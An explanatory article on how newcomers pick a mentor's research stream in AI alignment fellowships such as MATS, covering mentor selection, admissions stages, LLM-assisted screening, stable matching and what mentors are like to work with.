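# Choosing a first mentor's research stream in alignment fellowships

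## What a research stream is and what an entrant commits to

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, and how to detect and contain systems that do not. Much of it is experimental work on language models. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, lists several lines of work in a call for fellows: scalable oversight (supervising models that may outperform their supervisors), control (keeping systems harmless in adversarial conditions), model organisms (building deliberately misaligned models to study them), and interpretability (working out what happens inside a neural network). Other researchers work on mathematical theory, and training programmes for newcomers also cover policy, computer security and biosecurity.

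One way into alignment research is a mentored fellowship, in which an established researcher, the mentor, takes on one or more newcomers for roughly three to five months. Each newcomer works on a project within the mentor's agenda, the connected set of questions and methods that the mentor pursues over years. A stream consists of the mentor (or a small group of mentors), the agenda and the fellows who work on it. Entrants therefore choose a supervisor and a research topic together, often before they have done any alignment research. The choice may also affect what they later believe about AI risk and where they end up working, though how strongly is much harder to establish.

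MATS (Machine Alignment Transparency and Security, formerly ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) is the best documented of these programmes. It has run since late 2021 and has offices in Berkeley and London. Most of what is known about it comes from its own surveys and retrospectives, which are unusually detailed, though MATS is also trying to recruit applicants.

### Why programmes start from the mentor

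MATS chooses its mentors first, then admits fellows to each mentor's specification. In its retrospective on the winter 2023–24 cohort, MATS explained that it does this mainly because mentors are the best judges of who can contribute to their projects. It also does so because the number of places depends on funding, which depends partly on how enthusiastic funders are about that cohort's mentors. Both reasons reflect a shortage of mentor time, which MATS regarded as its limiting constraint. Of the mentors it surveyed, 95% expected an additional fellow to slow progress on their own projects.

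Mentors give up research time to supervise fellows, so they have good reason to prefer fellows whose work advances their own agenda. Consistent with this, "advancing my particular projects" was among the benefits that mentors in the survey named most often, alongside helping new researchers and gaining experience as a mentor. A stream is therefore a poor place to compare research agendas, though the exchange is no cause for cynicism.

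MATS wants its mentors to form a "diverse portfolio of research bets", so that the programme can still do some good if particular agendas prove unviable. Before its summer 2023 cohort, it described a similar aim of pursuing many research directions in parallel, as far as the supply of mentors and talent made that prudent. A fellow takes on only one of these dozens of bets, and so lacks that protection if the agenda fails. MATS also gives weight to "exploration value" when it chooses mentors, so an applicant can infer from a stream's inclusion that MATS thought the agenda worth trying, but not that MATS thought it would probably work.

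### MATS in late 2026

The current MATS cohort, the first held in autumn, began on 28 September 2026 and runs for 10 weeks, to 4 December. MATS describes it as part of a move to three fellowships a year. The winter cohort is next and will run for 12 weeks, from 19 January to 10 April 2027. Fellows normally work 40 hours a week in Berkeley or London, with some exceptions for remote work. For the winter cohort, MATS offers a $19,200 stipend, a $24,000 computing budget, housing and food.

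The programme has seven tracks, or broad research areas: Empirical, Theory, Strategy & Forecasting, Policy & Governance, Systems Security, Founding & Field-Building, and Biosecurity. The last two are new this autumn. Each track contains several streams. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, each stream has a research agenda and one or more mentors who guide fellows through related projects. Applicants enter by track, then apply to particular streams, and a two-sided ranking determines the offers.

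Streams vary widely in size. One biosecurity mentor in the MATS autumn listing mentions a single "partner fellow". Anthropic coordinates a much larger stream that pools mentors. In the summer 2026 version, which MATS called the "megastream", dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and other organisations were due to pitch projects to the fellows.

Fellows spend most of their week without their mentor, though they can expect at least one hour a week with them, plus messages on Slack. In winter 2023–24, fellows estimated that their mentors spent a median of two hours a week communicating with them, and a mean of three.

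A research manager, a MATS employee who is not the fellow's mentor, provides some of the support that the mentor doesn't. Research managers meet weekly with most fellows and mentors. They help with planning and stalled projects, and MATS says they also offer career advice and help with applications.

The research manager supports the fellow but also reports to the mentor. MATS's earlier support staff typically met fellows but not mentors. MATS valued this separation because fellows could tell these staff about problems they would not take to the person evaluating them. In the pilot of the newer role, the research manager turned each week's check-ins into a report for the mentor. One mentor later welcomed these updates because they could reveal things the fellow had not mentioned directly. MATS had planned to pass on such information with the fellow's consent. Mentors credited the arrangement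 with catching problems early, but a fellow who wants to complain about the mentor may still prefer the community manager, whose job MATS tries to keep separate from evaluation.

The main programme has two milestones. Around the middle, fellows submit a Research Plan. In the winter 2023–24 version, they had to set out a threat model (how AI could cause the harm that motivates the research), a theory of change (how the work would reduce that harm) and a plan for a specific project. Fellows therefore have to write down why their project matters, but a reader can't tell from the plan whether they worked out the reasons themselves or took them from their mentor. The programme ends with a symposium, where fellows gave 10-minute talks in early 2024 and for which the summer 2026 plan called for posters.

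Fellows can then apply for an extension of 6 to 12 months, funded by MATS. They need a strong project and their mentor's endorsement, and in recent cohorts MATS has accepted about 80% of those who applied. In January 2026 it reported that about 75% of all fellows continue, and that the extension makes up roughly 60% of fellows' total time in the programme. As a check, if three-quarters of a cohort stay for 26 weeks after a 12-week start, the extension accounts for 62% of the time, and if those fellows all stay for a year, it accounts for 76%. So most entrants spend nine to fifteen months in the programme, including the initial three. This was less true in spring 2024, when the extension lasted four months and had 36 fellows.

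Cohorts have grown over the same period. MATS had 63 fellows in winter 2023–24. It expected to take about 80 for winter 2024–25, when 87 prospective mentors had asked for a total of 223 fellows, and it planned for 120 in summer 2026. The number of mentors rose faster, from 20 in winter 2023–24 (the same retrospective also lists 23) to a planned 100 in summer 2026. The ratio therefore falls from about three fellows per mentor to 1.2. This does not mean that nearly every fellow now has a mentor to themselves, because mentors in a pooled stream share projects and some may supervise nobody.

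### Other programmes

Not every fellowship asks newcomers to choose a mentor on entry. SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, comes closest to doing so. It is part-time and remote, and its *Advice for applying* advises people to look for individual projects that match their skills. SPAR expected to accept over 200 people in autumn 2025 and offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026.

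LASR Labs, a London programme where participants write a paper in teams of three or four, opened applications for its January 2027 round before announcing the supervisors. Applicants to the Anthropic Fellows Program first choose between broad tracks, and mentors and projects come later. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* lists AI safety, AI security and reinforcement learning among the tracks.

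At Astra, a five-month fellowship at the Constellation research centre in Berkeley, a "stream" is closer to a MATS track. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* lists two streams, one empirical and one for strategy and governance. According to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*, fellows in the empirical stream get their mentors and hear project pitches at the start of the programme.

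| Programme | Length and format | Size | What one applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months, full-time | More than 200 fellows since early 2025 | A broad track; mentor and project follow |
| Astra, at Constellation | 5 months, full-time, mainly in Berkeley | More than 25 mentors in strategy and governance alone | One of two broad streams |
| SPAR | 3 months, part-time, remote | More than 130 projects in spring 2026 | An individual project |
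| LASR Labs | 13 weeks, full-time, London | Teams of 3–4 | The programme as a whole |

A few programmes give fellows still more independence from a mentor's agenda. In GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track*, fellows spend two weeks exploring AI governance and then choose their own topic with a supervisor's input. Constellation considers some Astra applicants for an "independent" route with no mentor, but only those with several years of full-time work in AI safety.

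### What a place in a stream fixes

At MATS, joining a stream usually determines a fellow's supervisor and always narrows their choice of topic, though how much depends on the mentor. In an autumn stream on scheming (roughly, AI systems that deceive their overseers to pursue other aims), every project must follow a direction the mentors have already published. The biosecurity mentor with the single fellow allows a wide choice of topics, subject to agreement.

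The mentor also becomes the fellow's main referee. The extension requires the mentor's endorsement, and MATS has noted that mentors may evaluate fellows for outside grantmakers, which can make fellows reluctant to reveal problems. Fellowships also ask for references, and Constellation encourages applicants to Astra's empirical stream to include one from within its own network where possible. A fellow who has had only one alignment supervisor will probably name that person.

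An entrant also commits to a set of daily colleagues. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small non-profit in Berkeley, has its MATS fellows work in its own offices, where a typical fellow spends about a quarter of the time collaborating or learning about other people's research. In Anthropic's pooled stream, some project teams meet every day without their mentors. These colleagues may well do more of the everyday teaching than the mentor does. When MATS surveyed its alumni, 82% called their peers the most valuable part of the programme or a significant portion of its value, compared with 72% for mentorship. But the question covered peers across MATS, who share offices and meals regardless of stream, so it doesn't measure what stream-mates in particular contribute.

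Joining a stream leaves much undecided. The exact research question is often not settled when fellows arrive, and fellows in Anthropic's pooled stream learn who their primary mentor is only in the second week. Fellows can attend seminars on other agendas and find collaborators elsewhere in the cohort. The extension is optional, and fellows do not have to agree with their mentor or stay in the mentor's line of work after the programme ends.

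### Skill, framing and persistence

A mentor can influence a fellow in three ways, any of which can happen without the others. The fellow may learn skills from the mentor, such as designing an experiment, debugging it and noticing when a result is spurious. The fellow may adopt the mentor's framing, meaning a view of which risks matter, which questions are worth asking and what counts as progress. The fellow may also persist in the mentor's agenda after the programme.

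Two interpretability streams can teach similar skills but frame the research differently. Neel Nanda, who has worked with about 60 MATS fellows, takes what he calls a pragmatic approach. He asks what stands in the way of a good outcome by the time of AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human-level abilities), picks problems that researchers can study on today's models, and uses whatever tool suits, including reading a model's written reasoning. ARC wants a systematic, theoretically grounded explanation of why networks behave as they do. A fellow could learn a lot about neural networks in either stream, but the two would probably teach different ideas about whether a useful method that nobody can fully explain counts as progress.

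What researchers call taste is harder to separate from the mentor's own preferences. MATS aims to develop depth (mastery of a specialist field), breadth (familiarity with the wider landscape) and taste, which it defines as good judgment about research direction, including which questions to investigate and when to abandon a line of work. Fellows in winter 2023–24 rated their own improvement at 1.53 points out of 10 for depth, 1.93 for breadth and 1.35 for taste. The taste rating is the hardest to interpret, because a fellow who now picks the questions the mentor would pick may have learned to judge well or may have learned what the mentor likes. The second case can amount to deference, which means acting on someone else's judgment without having worked out the reasons. A self-rating cannot distinguish the two cases, and the fellow may not know which one applies.

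Persistence in an agenda is easier to observe, at least in single cases. During Astra, Aryan Bhatt worked with Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, the organisation that established the AI control agenda. Bhatt now runs a team at Redwood and mentors at Astra. Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean began the scenario that became *AI 2027* with Daniel Kokotajlo at Astra, and later co-founded the AI Futures Project. Constellation uses these stories to recruit, so they show that some fellows persist but not how often. They also don't show why. A job offer or an unfinished paper can keep someone in an agenda whose framing they find unconvincing, and a fellow who is convinced may carry the framing into a different line of work.

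The usual headline figures do not show whether fellows change subject, because they count everyone who remains in the field. MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 have remained, a figure that would include a fellow who left interpretability for AI control.

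## How streams are selected and applicants matched to them

MATS turns away more than half of the researchers who offer to mentor, so applicants choose only from the streams that remain. Mentors then pick from the applicants, and an applicant's ranking of streams matters only among those whose mentors picked them.

### How MATS chooses its mentors

For winter 2024–25, 87 people offered to mentor at MATS. Together they wanted nearly three times as many fellows as the 80 or so MATS expected to admit. In its post on mentor selection, MATS calls its solution a "chain of trust". MATS selects advisors, advisors select mentors, mentors select fellows, and fellows often select their own projects. MATS staff give input at every step, but they don't need to be experts in every branch of AI safety.

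MATS listed about 100 possible advisors, invited around 30, and went ahead with the 12 who were available. They came from safety non-profits, safety teams at large AI companies, policy think tanks and grantmakers. Most worked in several fields, so the counts here overlap. Six worked on control or red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), six on interpretability, five on evaluations or demonstrations of alignment, and five on governance, national security or information security. Only three worked on theory (cooperative AI, value alignment or agent foundations), and only one of those worked on agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are and how they reason.

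Each prospective mentor described their field, their research and mentoring experience, the projects they might supervise and the number of fellows they wanted. Advisors gave each application an overall rating from 1 to 10. They could also recommend a minimum and an ideal number of fellows, state how confident they were and declare conflicts of interest. Most advisors rated only people whose work they knew. The median application had four reviews, and all had at least three except one that arrived late and had a single reviewer.

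MATS worked mainly from the average ratings, taking confidence and conflicts into account. As a rule of thumb, it accepted everyone at 7 or above, then chose some of those between 5 and 7 to make the research more diverse, partly to offset biases it thought its group of advisors might have. For neglected areas, it paid special attention to the advisors who specialised in them. MATS set both cut-offs partly with the 80 places in mind, so they could change with funding or the number of applicants.

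MATS also used the advisors' ratings and recommendations to decide how many fellows each mentor could take, adding ratings from research managers and previous fellows for returning mentors. Some mentors took fewer fellows than they were offered, and MATS gave those places to other mentors or to people on its waiting list. It also accepted one very prominent researcher who expressed interest after the numbers were supposed to be final. 77 fellows joined. A large stream is some evidence that advisors rated the mentor well, but a small one may just mean that the mentor was busy.

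### Which agendas the process favours

MATS published the results for each of the five tracks it had at the time. The "Agency" track covered theoretical work on how ideal agents behave, interact and come to share goals. The acceptance rates below are calculated from the published counts, which cover 86 of the 87 applicants.

| Track, winter 2024–25 | Applied to mentor | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Fellows |
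|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% | 24 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% | 17 |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% | 18 |
| Governance and strategy | 15 | 6 | 40% | 8 |
| Agency | 15 | 6 | 40% | 10 |

Researchers in oversight, control and evaluations had the highest acceptance rates, and those in interpretability had the lowest. Advisors favouring their own fields wouldn't explain this well, since half of them worked on control but just as many worked on interpretability. Interpretability's rate may have been low because MATS wanted less of it. After the winter 2023–24 cohort, MATS had announced that it would set up an advisory board for mentor selection and move its portfolio away from "such a large interpretability dominance". The counts don't show how much of the low rate came from that policy and how much from lower ratings.

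Accepted interpretability mentors received the most fellows, averaging 2.6 each, compared with 1.3 for governance mentors. Interpretability therefore had 18% of the mentors but 23% of the fellows' places. An applicant who counts only the streams in a track can misjudge how many places it has.

Averaging the advisors' ratings favours agendas that most informed people think are decent over agendas that split opinion. If four advisors all give a proposal a 7, it is accepted. If two give it a 9 and two give it a 4, the average is 6.5, and it is accepted only if MATS chooses it for the sake of diversity. This discretionary band and the weight on specialists partly offset the effect. An agenda also can't enter the process without an established researcher who wants to supervise work on it.

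When MATS published this account, a commenter objected that the aggregate figures gave outsiders almost no way to judge the advisors. MATS replied that anonymity made ratings more honest, as in peer review, but it later named ten of the twelve advisors. They include Ethan Perez, Buck Shlegeris and Neel Nanda, whom MATS also listed as mentors for the same cohort. Advisors had to declare conflicts, and MATS ignored any ratings they gave themselves. Some overlap is hard to avoid in a field this small, but it meant that researchers with their own streams helped decide which other streams applicants would see.

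MATS planned to use almost the same process for summer 2025, with five additional advisors. For that cohort, 115 people applied to mentor, and a reader later counted 55 mentors on the MATS website, equal to 48% of the applicants. The summer 2026 cohort was to have 100 mentors, so the cut-offs may well have changed.

### Admission before 2026

For most of its history, MATS let each stream run its own admissions. In the winter 2022 round, applicants answered selection questions written by the mentor they wanted, and MATS warned that these could be quite hard. People could apply to several streams, which assessed them independently, but MATS suggested that one strong application might be better than several moderate ones. It also accepted applicants who had their own research proposals and no mentor, but expected to be more selective with them.

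By winter 2024–25, MATS also had a general application form, with further requirements for particular mentors. If several mentors accepted the same applicant, MATS generally let the applicant choose between them after any interviews.

Many technical streams required CodeSignal, a standardised coding test, while others set their own work tests or reasoning questions. MATS told applicants to expect a final interview with most streams. For winter 2026, applicants still had to apply to each stream separately, according to MATS's *Neel Nanda stream applications due August 29*. This meant repeated work for applicants, and mentors had to read every application to their stream without a common measure for comparing them.

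### The central review of summer 2026

In summer 2026 MATS moved to a central review. The most detailed account of it is *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an analysis of MATS application data generated on 10 May 2026. The website that hosts it lists no author or publisher. The analysis draws on what look like internal records from five cohorts, and it was written to help plan the autumn 2026 admissions. Its counts are the best available, but they are sometimes inconsistent, and its conclusions occasionally go beyond what its tables support.

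About 2,200 people applied. In Stage 1 they described their background and motivation and picked tracks, and a large language model (LLM) screened out those who clearly fell below a minimum standard. The model also recommended for or against each applicant for each stream. Mentors could see these recommendations but made their own decisions, according to *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?*

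In Stage 2 an LLM scored the remaining applications against rubrics. For the Empirical track, the composite score was

0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills.

Technical execution was a weighted average of machine-learning engineering (0.50), software engineering (0.30) and mathematics (0.20). The system also multiplied the research-skills score by 1.0 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the streams they had applied to, by 0.85 if it was adjacent and by 0.60 if it was distant. Two equally skilled researchers could therefore get different scores depending on the streams they chose. This pushes people towards a first stream that resembles their past work.

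In Stage 3 the survivors applied to particular streams, which reviewed them and ranked the ones they wanted. Applicants could list as many streams as they liked. *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the following counts:

| Stage, summer 2026 | People | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90% |
| Reached Stage 3 | 804 | 36% |
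| Invited to a test or interview, or ranked | 519 | 24% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 9% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 6% |

The Stage 3 figure is doubtful because other parts of the same analysis give a total of 1,059 people who applied to streams. The later rows, which matter more to an applicant, show that getting onto a mentor's list was much harder than getting from the list to an offer. Two-thirds of the people ranked by any stream (126) got an offer, and the other 63 went on the waiting list. Of those with offers, 107 had selected the Empirical track, although many had selected other tracks too.

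Central scoring decided which applicants reached the mentors, but mentors did not have to follow it. *How consistent are streams with the central composite?* compares mentors' rankings with the composite score in 25 streams that ranked at least five applicants. The two rankings agreed noticeably in eight streams (a rank correlation above 0.3), while in seven the correlation was negative, meaning mentors tended to rank lower-scoring applicants higher. These correlations are unreliable because most streams ranked ten or fewer applicants, and with only five, chance alone would give a correlation of about 0.5 in either direction. Across groups of similar streams, interpretability mentors gave more weight to mathematics and research skills, while control and oversight mentors gave more to software engineering and soft skills, so an applicant whom one stream passes over may suit another well.

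That is a reason to apply to several. Mentors ranked 5.5% of people who applied to one or two streams, 18.7% of those who applied to three to five, and between 17% and 30% of each group that applied to more. *Does applying to more streams improve an applicant's chances?* attributes most of this to stronger candidates applying more widely, but its own model supports that less than the text suggests. With both factors included, the standardised coefficient was 0.28 for the number of streams and 0.19 for the composite score. This doesn't prove that adding streams helps, since people with broad experience have more streams to choose from. But adding streams only requires a few short answers, so applying to just one or two looks like a poor choice unless no others appeal.

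### The current stages

The winter 2027 round follows the current procedure, and its first stage closed on 6 September 2026. According to MATS, the general application asked for two long answers, a 20-minute reasoning test, contact details for two referees and, for some tracks, answers to further questions. Empirical track applicants who pass go on to central evaluations, which consist of one or two standardised assessments of research taste and technical implementation, including a coding assessment of three to five hours. Those who do well enough then apply to particular streams and rank them. In the other tracks, applicants who pass the general application go straight to choosing streams.

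Mentors have from October to early November to review their applicants, often with interviews and work tests, and to rank the people they would like to work with. A final matching uses both mentors' and applicants' rankings, and each successful applicant gets a single offer, due in the first half of November. MATS compares the process to applying to PhD supervisors, but the comparison fits the application stage better than the offer stage, because a PhD applicant can hold two offers and visit both departments before choosing.

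Applicants rank streams in Stage 2, before mentors interview them in Stage 3. In its guidance, MATS mentions no chance to revise the ranking after an interview. If there is none, applicants now commit to an order before they have spoken to most of the mentors, whereas under the older system they could compare offers. Ranking before interviews also makes it more important than it used to be to read mentors' papers or talk to former fellows beforehand. Anyone invited to an interview in a later round may want to ask whether the ranking is still open.

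A pooled stream counts as one entry. MATS's *Summer 2026* explains that one application covered every mentor in the Anthropic-led "megastream". Applicants could name the mentors they were interested in, but they were matched to the pool rather than to a particular mentor.

### Neel Nanda's trial period

Neel Nanda, who was running an interpretability team at Google DeepMind when he wrote his call for winter 2026, selects fellows by having applicants do research. According to *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open*, applicants spent about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice, then sent him a write-up. They could take two more hours to write its executive summary.

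The best 32 or so applicants entered a paid, five-week online "exploration phase". They spent the first three weeks part-time, learning the methods and doing small projects, and the last two full-time on a research sprint in pairs. Nanda then chose about eight people for the 12-week programme, based largely on the sprint. The summer 2026 round kept the same numbers. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025) gives a deadline of 23 December, an exploration phase from 2 February to 6 March and a research phase starting on 1 June. In both rounds, applicants had to start Nanda's task before or around when the other streams opened for applications. Future applicants will need to check whether the route is still running and when it closes.

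Nanda asks for so much because he wants to find people who can do the work, including those whose CVs don't show it. He says the task is a fairly realistic simulation of research, but that his assessments are still very noisy. In summer 2025, five of his eight fellows had little previous experience of this kind of research. Applicants who spend five weeks on a mentor's kind of problem, alongside 30 other people doing the same, also learn much more about the stream than they would from reading a project description.

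Three-quarters of the people in Nanda's exploration phase don't get through, and he warns that some find the competition very stressful. Taking part is also hard for people with full-time jobs. Applicants can pick any problem, but Nanda says he is more excited by ones that match his research interests. His fellows may therefore share some of his views before he teaches them anything, which would make it harder to tell how much a mentor changes a fellow's mind.

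People whom Nanda doesn't take after the exploration phase may still benefit from it. He reports that in summer 2025, five people who did only that phase found other MATS mentors through it, and that he helped eight to ten write papers based on their sprints. Another interpretability mentor interviews sprint participants whom Nanda doesn't take, according to MATS's *Arthur Conmy*.

*Did the special-advance pathways add value?* (May 2026) identifies 23 of Nanda's trainees in the regular summer 2026 admissions. Streams ranked 13 of them (57%), compared with 19% of all Empirical applicants in Stage 3, and eight of those 13 had failed the central Stage 2 screen. This could mean that the sprint reveals talent the composite score misses. But the data don't separate rankings by other mentors from rankings in Nanda's own process, so part of the difference may come from Nanda choosing people he had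 already chosen once.

### How a two-sided match works

Suppose there are three applicants, A, B and C, and three streams, X, Y and Z, with one place each. Each applicant ranks all three streams, and each stream's mentor ranks all three applicants.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant A | X | Y | Z |
| Applicant B | X | Z | Y |
| Applicant C | Y | X | Z |
| Stream X | B | A | C |
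| Stream Y | A | C | B |
| Stream Z | A | B | C |

A standard way to combine applicants' and streams' rankings is applicant-proposing deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley described in 1962. Each applicant proposes to their favourite stream. Each stream provisionally keeps the best applicant that has proposed to it and rejects the rest, and anyone rejected proposes to the next stream on their list. Acceptance is called "deferred" because no match is final until the proposals stop.

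1. A and B propose to X, and C proposes to Y. X prefers B, so it keeps B and rejects A. Y keeps C for now.
2. A proposes to Y. Y prefers A to C, so it takes A and drops C.
3. C proposes to X, which prefers B and says no.
4. C proposes to Z, which has nobody and accepts.

The result is B–X, A–Y and C–Z, which gives B a first choice, A a second and C a third. C would prefer X or Y but can't arrange a switch, because both streams ranked the applicants they got above C. A would prefer X, but X ranked B above A. The match is therefore stable, meaning that no applicant and stream would both prefer each other to what they got.

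Under this procedure, applicants cannot get a stream they like better by misreporting their ranking, whatever other applicants do, as long as they can list as many streams as they want. Ranking an unlikely stream first does not reduce an applicant's chances at their second choice, because if the first stream rejects them, they are considered for the second as if they had ranked it first.

Other procedures lack this property. Suppose the lists are the same, but streams make final decisions in each round. X takes B and Y takes C in the first round. X rejects A, who then finds Y full and ends up in Z, A's last choice. If A had ranked Y first, Y would have taken A over C. A loses a place in Y by ranking honestly, so applicants have to guess which streams are within reach before deciding which to rank first.

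In its guidance to applicants, MATS doesn't name an algorithm and says only that the final matching process uses both sides' rankings and sends out one offer. Applicants therefore can't assume that the guarantee for honest ranking applies to them. They also can't tell whether mentors see their rankings. If mentors do, and favour people who put them first, an applicant's ranking could affect a mentor's decision as well as the match.

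Even so, ranking streams honestly is probably best. To gain from a false order, A would have to know that X preferred B and that Y preferred A to C, and applicants almost never know such things. If X had actually wanted A, A would have lost their first choice by moving Y to the top. Strategic ranking makes more sense for applicants with strong private evidence, such as a mentor telling them they won't get a place, but even then it may not help. Leaving out any stream they would turn down also makes sense, because when applicants get only one offer, an unwanted match can use up their only chance in that round.

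### How the summer 2026 match turned out

By the time of the May analysis, 108 people had accepted offers. *Stream–applicant matching* compares the stream each person joined with the preference list they had submitted. Forty joined their first choice, 21 their second and five their third. Another 24 joined a stream they had ranked fourth or lower, and 18 joined a stream that did not appear on a preference list.

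The analysis gives two success rates from these numbers. The page on matching reports that 61% got one of their top three choices, while the overview, *10.0 process & design questions*, puts the rate at about 73%. Both rates count the same 66 people, and the 61% is out of all 108. The overview doesn't state its denominator, but dividing by the 90 people whose stream was on their list gives 73%.

Which figure is better depends on how many of the 18 submitted a preference list. According to one part of the analysis, none of them did; according to another, they often didn't. Anyone who submitted no list should be left out of the calculation, since they can't have missed their top three, while anyone who joined a stream that wasn't on their list should count as a miss. The true figure for top-three choices is therefore between 61% and 73%, and for first choices alone it is between 37% and 44%.

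By a rough estimate, these rates are better than chance. The estimate depends on how many streams people list, since anyone who lists only three and is matched gets a top-three choice. If those who accepted offers had applied to about as many streams as ranked applicants in general, ranked all of them, and been matched to one at random, around 45% would have got a top-three choice and a little under 20% their first. The real proportions are well above that. The matching process may not be the reason, because people tend to prefer the streams they are best qualified for, and mentors are likely to agree with them about that.

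These figures cover only people who accepted an offer, so they don't give an applicant's odds of getting into a favourite stream. Of the 126 people with offers, 18 did not accept (a different 18 from those above), and perhaps some of them had been matched with a stream they didn't much want. Of the 1,059 people who applied to particular streams, 40 joined their first choice, which is less than 4%. The figures show that once mentors want somebody, that person's preferences have a good chance of being met, but also that at least 24 people, more than a fifth of those who accepted, began in an agenda they had ranked fourth or lower.

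### How well selection predicts later performance

Mentors at MATS rate their fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its mission. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* tests whether the applications could have predicted these ratings. The features included coding-test scores, education and, in the later cohorts, central reviewers' scores for things like research independence and publications. According to the analysis, such features explain at most about a quarter of the variance in the ratings.

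In the separate cohort results, the share explained was 8% in winter 2024–25, 34% in summer 2025 and 26% in winter 2026. The summer 2025 figure is clearly above a quarter, but each calculation used only 55 to 67 fellows. With so few people and half a dozen or more features, pure noise would appear to explain about 10%, so the real predictive power is probably lower than 34% or 26%.

The data also cover only people whom MATS had admitted. If the weakest applicants never get in, the rest look similar on paper, and their applications are a poor guide to the differences between them. A height requirement for a basketball team would weaken the link between height and points scored in the same way. So the finding doesn't mean that selection is worthless. In summer 2026 the composite seems to have identified applicants mentors didn't want, since streams ranked almost nobody from the lowest-scoring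 part of Stage 3. It was much less useful for choosing between good candidates.

In three cohorts, applicants with higher scores on the CodeSignal coding test were clearly more likely to get in, but among those admitted, the scores had almost no relation to mentors' ratings. The analysis recommends giving the test less weight. The Empirical track still includes a coding assessment for winter 2027, though the public description doesn't specify which one.

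Mentors' ratings are an imperfect measure. The four ratings mostly rise and fall together, which suggests that mentors base them all on one general impression of a fellow. Mentors are also rating people they picked themselves. *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* finds average ratings between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in every cohort from summer 2024 to winter 2026, with no obvious jump in winter 2026, when MATS added some central review. There were no ratings yet for summer 2026, the first fully central round, so it is unclear whether the new system finds better fellows or only reduces the amount mentors have to read.

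Applicants can infer little from a rejection, particularly one that came late in the process. MATS doesn't hold earlier applications against people, and in summer 2026 streams ranked 15% of returning applicants, compared with 6% of first-timers. Much of that gap had opened before mentors saw the applications. Some returning applicants may have improved since they last applied, and some weaker ones presumably didn't reapply.

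## How applicants compare mentors before ranking them

Stream descriptions usually give more detail about the research than about what the mentor is like to work for. Raymond Douglas tried to supply more of that information after spending the summer of 2023 as a MATS fellow, in a cohort of 60 fellows and 15 mentors. His LessWrong post that November, *Picking Mentors For Research Programmes*, lists about a dozen ways mentors differ and treats the choice as a trade-off between them. His experience covers only one summer, but two later first-person accounts, one from an applicant and one from a fellow, mostly match his description.

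### The kind of fellow a mentor wants

Some mentors want an engineer to implement experiments they have already designed. Others want someone closer to a research assistant, who helps develop the agenda, or an independent lead, who finds a new line of research in the mentor's area. Douglas saw some fellows waver at the start because they expected direction from a mentor who wanted them to find their own, and others who got a ready-made project but would have liked more freedom. Mentors also varied in how clearly they explained what they wanted.

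The role affects what a fellow gets to practise. An engineer may run many experiments without ever choosing a research question, while an independent lead chooses from the start but may go weeks without a workable project. MATS mentors have noted in interviews that many fellows get discouraged when they don't find a promising direction quickly. Newcomers who like the idea of independence should probably consider how they would cope with that.

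Douglas's rough impression was that junior mentors more often wanted collaborators, while senior mentors with developed agendas tended to want either people who would run experiments or people who needed little direction. One mentor who replied to his post fit his description of junior mentors. This mentor had about four years of machine-learning research experience, a little over two of them in AI safety, and wanted fellows to join existing projects or start closely related ones. The mentor also had plenty of engineering work, but only for people who asked for it, and said that anyone who wanted to develop ideas from scratch would do better elsewhere.

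### Availability, standards and feedback

A mentor's location is a poor guide to how much attention fellows get. In 2023, some mentors came to the office regularly, while others who lived in the Bay Area almost never did. Douglas's mentor was on another continent, yet he doubts that his team was in the bottom quarter for mentor time. How mentors spend that time also matters, such as whether they comment on drafts and how fully they answer messages. A fellow from the winter 2026 cohort found that mentors were usually busy but had some free time, so fellows who replied quickly on Slack could get some valuable feedback midweek.

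Remote mentoring has drawbacks even when the mentor gives enough hours. Douglas found it harder to have open-ended conversations remotely and easier to hide a lack of progress. His team treated their mentor as a boss who expected reports, and he wishes they had realised sooner that they could treat the mentor more as a collaborator. Research managers may catch some of these problems. Fellows can also be remote themselves. For summer 2026, MATS said that the stream would determine whether a fellow worked in Berkeley, in London or remotely, so applicants who can't move need to check each stream's location before ranking any.

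Standards include both hours and pressure to publish, which don't always go together. Fellows stayed late more often in some of the 2023 streams, and were under more pressure to publish in some. The winter 2026 fellow thought that most people worked 10 to 12 hours on weekdays and a few more at the weekend, which comes to over 50 hours a week rather than the official 40. This fellow found the pace surprisingly sustainable, partly because MATS took care of things like food and housing. Someone with children or a health condition might not, so it would help them to ask former fellows of the stream they're considering what hours they kept.

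Applicants can easily confuse how direct a mentor is with how supportive the mentor is. Douglas doesn't think any mentor would refuse to give an opinion, but some volunteer their doubts and others wait for a fellow to ask, so their silence doesn't mean approval. The winter 2026 fellow was on Team Shard, the stream run by Alex Turner and Alex Cloud, where each project had just under an hour every Thursday to discuss its results and plans. The fellow valued the precise comments, but often found it a little soul-crushing to learn that a full day's work had been doomed from the start. A newcomer who needs encouragement might prefer a gentler mentor, at the risk of hearing about such mistakes later.

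Douglas also raises mentors' professional boundaries, a subject he admits is awkward. Berkeley has a social scene with wild parties, romances and old grievances, and some mentors are in or close to it. He thought some mentors kept work and social life apart better than others. This matters to fellows because they depend on their mentor's good opinion after the programme.

### Expertise, connections and money for experiments

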